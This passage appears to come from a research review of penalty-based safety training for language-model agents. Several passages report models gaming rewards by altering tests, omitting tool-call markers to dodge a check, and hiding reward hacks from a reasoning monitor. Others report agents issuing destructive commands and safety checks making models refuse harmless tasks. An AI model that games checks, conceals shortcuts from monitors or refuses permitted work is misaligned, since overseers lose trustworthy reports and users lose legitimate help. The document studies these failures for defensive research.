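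Training made the 4B-Base model much safer with almost no loss of visual ability. The two models that already followed instructions also became safer, but only by recovering safety they had lost when asked for a caption. Training brought the 4B model back to its safety level without captions, while the 2B model stayed about 5 points below its own.

Removing the direct reward for the answer lowered safety by 6.49 points when the model wrote a caption and by 5.31 when it answered directly. When the text-only model answered from the caption, safety fell by 1.81 points. Visual ability also fell by 1 to 1.7 points. This test removes the incentive to be useful along with the discount for risk, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

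Changing γ comes closer to doing that. In one comparison at an early stage of training, weakening the discount to a γ of 0.50 lowered safety by 1.45 points, and strengthening it to 0.20 raised safety by 1.68. Visual ability fell by 0.03 points with the weaker discount and by 0.45 with the stronger one. A penalty that works would be expected to change safety in these directions, but three repeated runs at a similar stage had a standard deviation of 1.14 points in safety, so the effect of either change could be mostly chance. Ma and colleagues also stopped this comparison before the rewards had levelled off, so a stronger discount may only make the model safer sooner.

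Safety scores can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. The untrained 2B-Base model did well on a benchmark in which an image contains a harmful list for the model to complete, but Ma and colleagues found that it was often just describing the empty list. Of 81 responses that changed from safe to harmful after training, 66 had originally been such descriptions. The model had been safe because it had failed to do the task, like the robot arm that rarely knocked over the mug because it rarely reached for the tap.

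### Penalised and rejected tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than prose, because ordinary code can enforce some rules about them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without such checks broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 per cent of runs. With the checks, agents could not break these rules and completed at least as many tasks.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies action masking to the tokens of a tool call. Suppose booking a flight is unsafe and booking a train is safe, and both tool names start with "book". MENTOR allows the shared beginning and blocks a token only if every tool name it could lead to is unsafe. As with other forms of masking, the model never makes the unsafe call, so it has no penalty to learn from.

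*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises forbidden actions without preventing them. A program checks the situation and the agent's action against fixed rules, and subtracts reward if the action breaks one. One rule requires the agent to read a file before changing it, and another forbids repeating a request that someone has just refused.

The penalty also helps with a weakness of GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails the task, all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. When an agent succeeds one time in ten, this happens to about 43 per cent of groups of eight. With a penalty, failures that broke a rule get a lower reward than those that didn't, so the model can still learn from them. But the penalty has no effect once no attempt in the group breaks the rule, which could allow the kind of forgetting seen in Pong.

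Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types commands into a real computer system. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five training runs of a small model.

| Measure | Reward for success only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
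| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by 82 per cent, and not because the agent did less. It is hard to tell whether the penalty reduced task success, because the model almost never solved the tasks anyway. Nothing blocked the agent's commands, so the result supports the claim that penalties can make a policy itself safer. However, the same rules apparently determined both the penalties and the violation counts, so a destructive command they didn't cover would have been neither penalised nor counted.

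In simpler simulated office tasks, the full method combined the penalty with rewards for following the rules and a few scripted examples of good behaviour. Nearly 100 per cent of episodes had no violations, and task success stayed high. Without those two additions, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that were both safe and successful. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and left only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing. A safety mechanism can cause a milder form of this inaction without any training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 a safety-checking step and a way to refuse made them turn down 19 and 24 per cent of harmless tasks respectively, up from none.

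*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter and a training reward based on the same check. The agent operates a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded. The filter tries each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulation and accepts it only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets noticeably worse. Otherwise the agent proposes something else, up to three times per step.

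With this filter, an untrained language model repaired the grid in all 120 test episodes. With a filter that checked only the total overload, with a 5 per cent tolerance, it repaired the grid in 96. The total can fall even as one line becomes more overloaded. If two overloads of 10 become 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one line's overload almost doubles, and a penalty based on the total would reward that change.

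Zhou and colleagues then used the line-by-line check as a reward for training and tested the agent with the filter off. Its score rose from 0.778 before training to 0.844 after. No other reward they tried improved the unfiltered agent's score. The gain is modest, but few studies of language-model agents report results without a filter.

Penalising bad tool calls does not always help. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained models on good and bad examples labelled by a checking program. They did no better than models trained on the good examples alone. The bad examples came from a stored collection, though, so the models were not learning from their own current mistakes.

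A model can also learn to avoid the check that determines its reward. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward required a model to make no tool calls in response to malicious prompts. The program that checked for calls recognised them by the markers around them, but models left out the markers while still trying to call tools. The researchers then trained a classifier to check whether the model had really refused.

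### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. In a programming task, for example, a model might alter the tests so that broken code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without completing the task. Developers might try to stop such shortcuts by penalising a model for reasoning about them.

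*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) tested the effect of penalising a model's reasoning on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. A second language model read the reasoning for signs of cheating and caught far more than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever this second model flagged the reasoning. The penalty removed some of the cheating at first. With further training, the model still cheated often but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed most of it.

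Google later found a similar effect in a run where the grader could see the model's written reasoning, which put that reasoning under direct training pressure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model's training. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

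In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It did not necessarily cause the increase in hacking, since reinforcement learning strengthens any shortcut that earns reward.

A larger penalty on the reasoning would not discourage silent shortcuts, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning incurs a penalty of 1. The shortcut is then worth 0 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the mentioned shortcut worth −99, but the silent one is still worth 1 and remains the best choice. If the penalty of 1 applied to the shortcut itself, the shortcut would be worth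 0 whether or not the model mentioned it, and the honest attempt would be the best choice.

The example assumes that the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. If the model has to work out the shortcut in its written reasoning, penalising that reasoning can also make it take the shortcut less often, which may be why OpenAI's penalty helped at first.

### Less cheating or less visible cheating

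The number of cases a monitor detects is the number of times the behaviour occurs multiplied by the share visible to the monitor. If detections fall by half, the model may be cheating half as often, or cheating just as often and revealing it half as often, and the detection rate alone does not show which.

Google's figures allow a rough separation. If the number of hacks changed in line with the model's solutions, the model produced 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start.

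| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled. Mentioned hacks fell by about 10 per cent, while hacking-related terms fell by 61 per cent. The model may have used fewer such terms for each hack, or written less about shortcuts it didn't take. Hacking became more common during the run, but anyone tracking only the terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

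Distinguishing what a model does from what it reports requires a measure of its behaviour that doesn't depend on its own account. Siegel and Turpin plant cues that point to a particular answer, then measure separately how often a cue influences the model's answer and how often the model admits it. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train models to mention such influences. These models still learned to exploit the cues, but they said so. A monitor would detect more cheating in them than in other models, mainly because they are more open about it.

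For programming tasks, evaluators can run hidden tests that a shortcut would fail. They can also inspect a random sample of the outputs that the monitor did not flag. If 300 such outputs contain no hacks, the rate of hacks among all unflagged outputs is probably below 1 per cent. These checks have to stay out of the training reward, or the model may learn to satisfy them as well.

SafeCap's gains look more reliable by this standard because the benchmarks scored the model's final answers, not the captions in which it describes the risk. Automatic judges did some of the scoring, but Ma and colleagues rechecked a sample by hand.

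### What applies to control tasks

Penalties in robotics and games are also limited by what the detector can catch. The Atari agent that found a corner its Blocker misjudged exploited the same weakness as the models that left out the tool-call marker. In both cases, the program that set the penalty failed to detect the behaviour. Li and Shi's agents that did nothing when they had only a penalty to learn from also resemble the spacecraft that avoided interventions by never landing.

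Concealment of the kind Google and OpenAI found is much less of a problem in most of the control experiments. Researchers count a drone's violations from its position and speed in the simulator, so the drone can lower the count only by staying within the limits. Unlike a language model, it doesn't write an account of its actions that it could change while acting the same way. A real robot can learn a similar kind of concealment if its safety check relies on something it can influence. For example, if a camera detects violations, a penalty may teach the robot to stay out of view.

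Language models also lack a natural equivalent of projection, which needs a meaningful distance between actions. Two sentences can differ by one word and have opposite effects, so a graded penalty has to come from the judge's scale, such as SafeCap's risk score. If that scale is wrong, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and no projection step corrects an unsafe action before it is executed.
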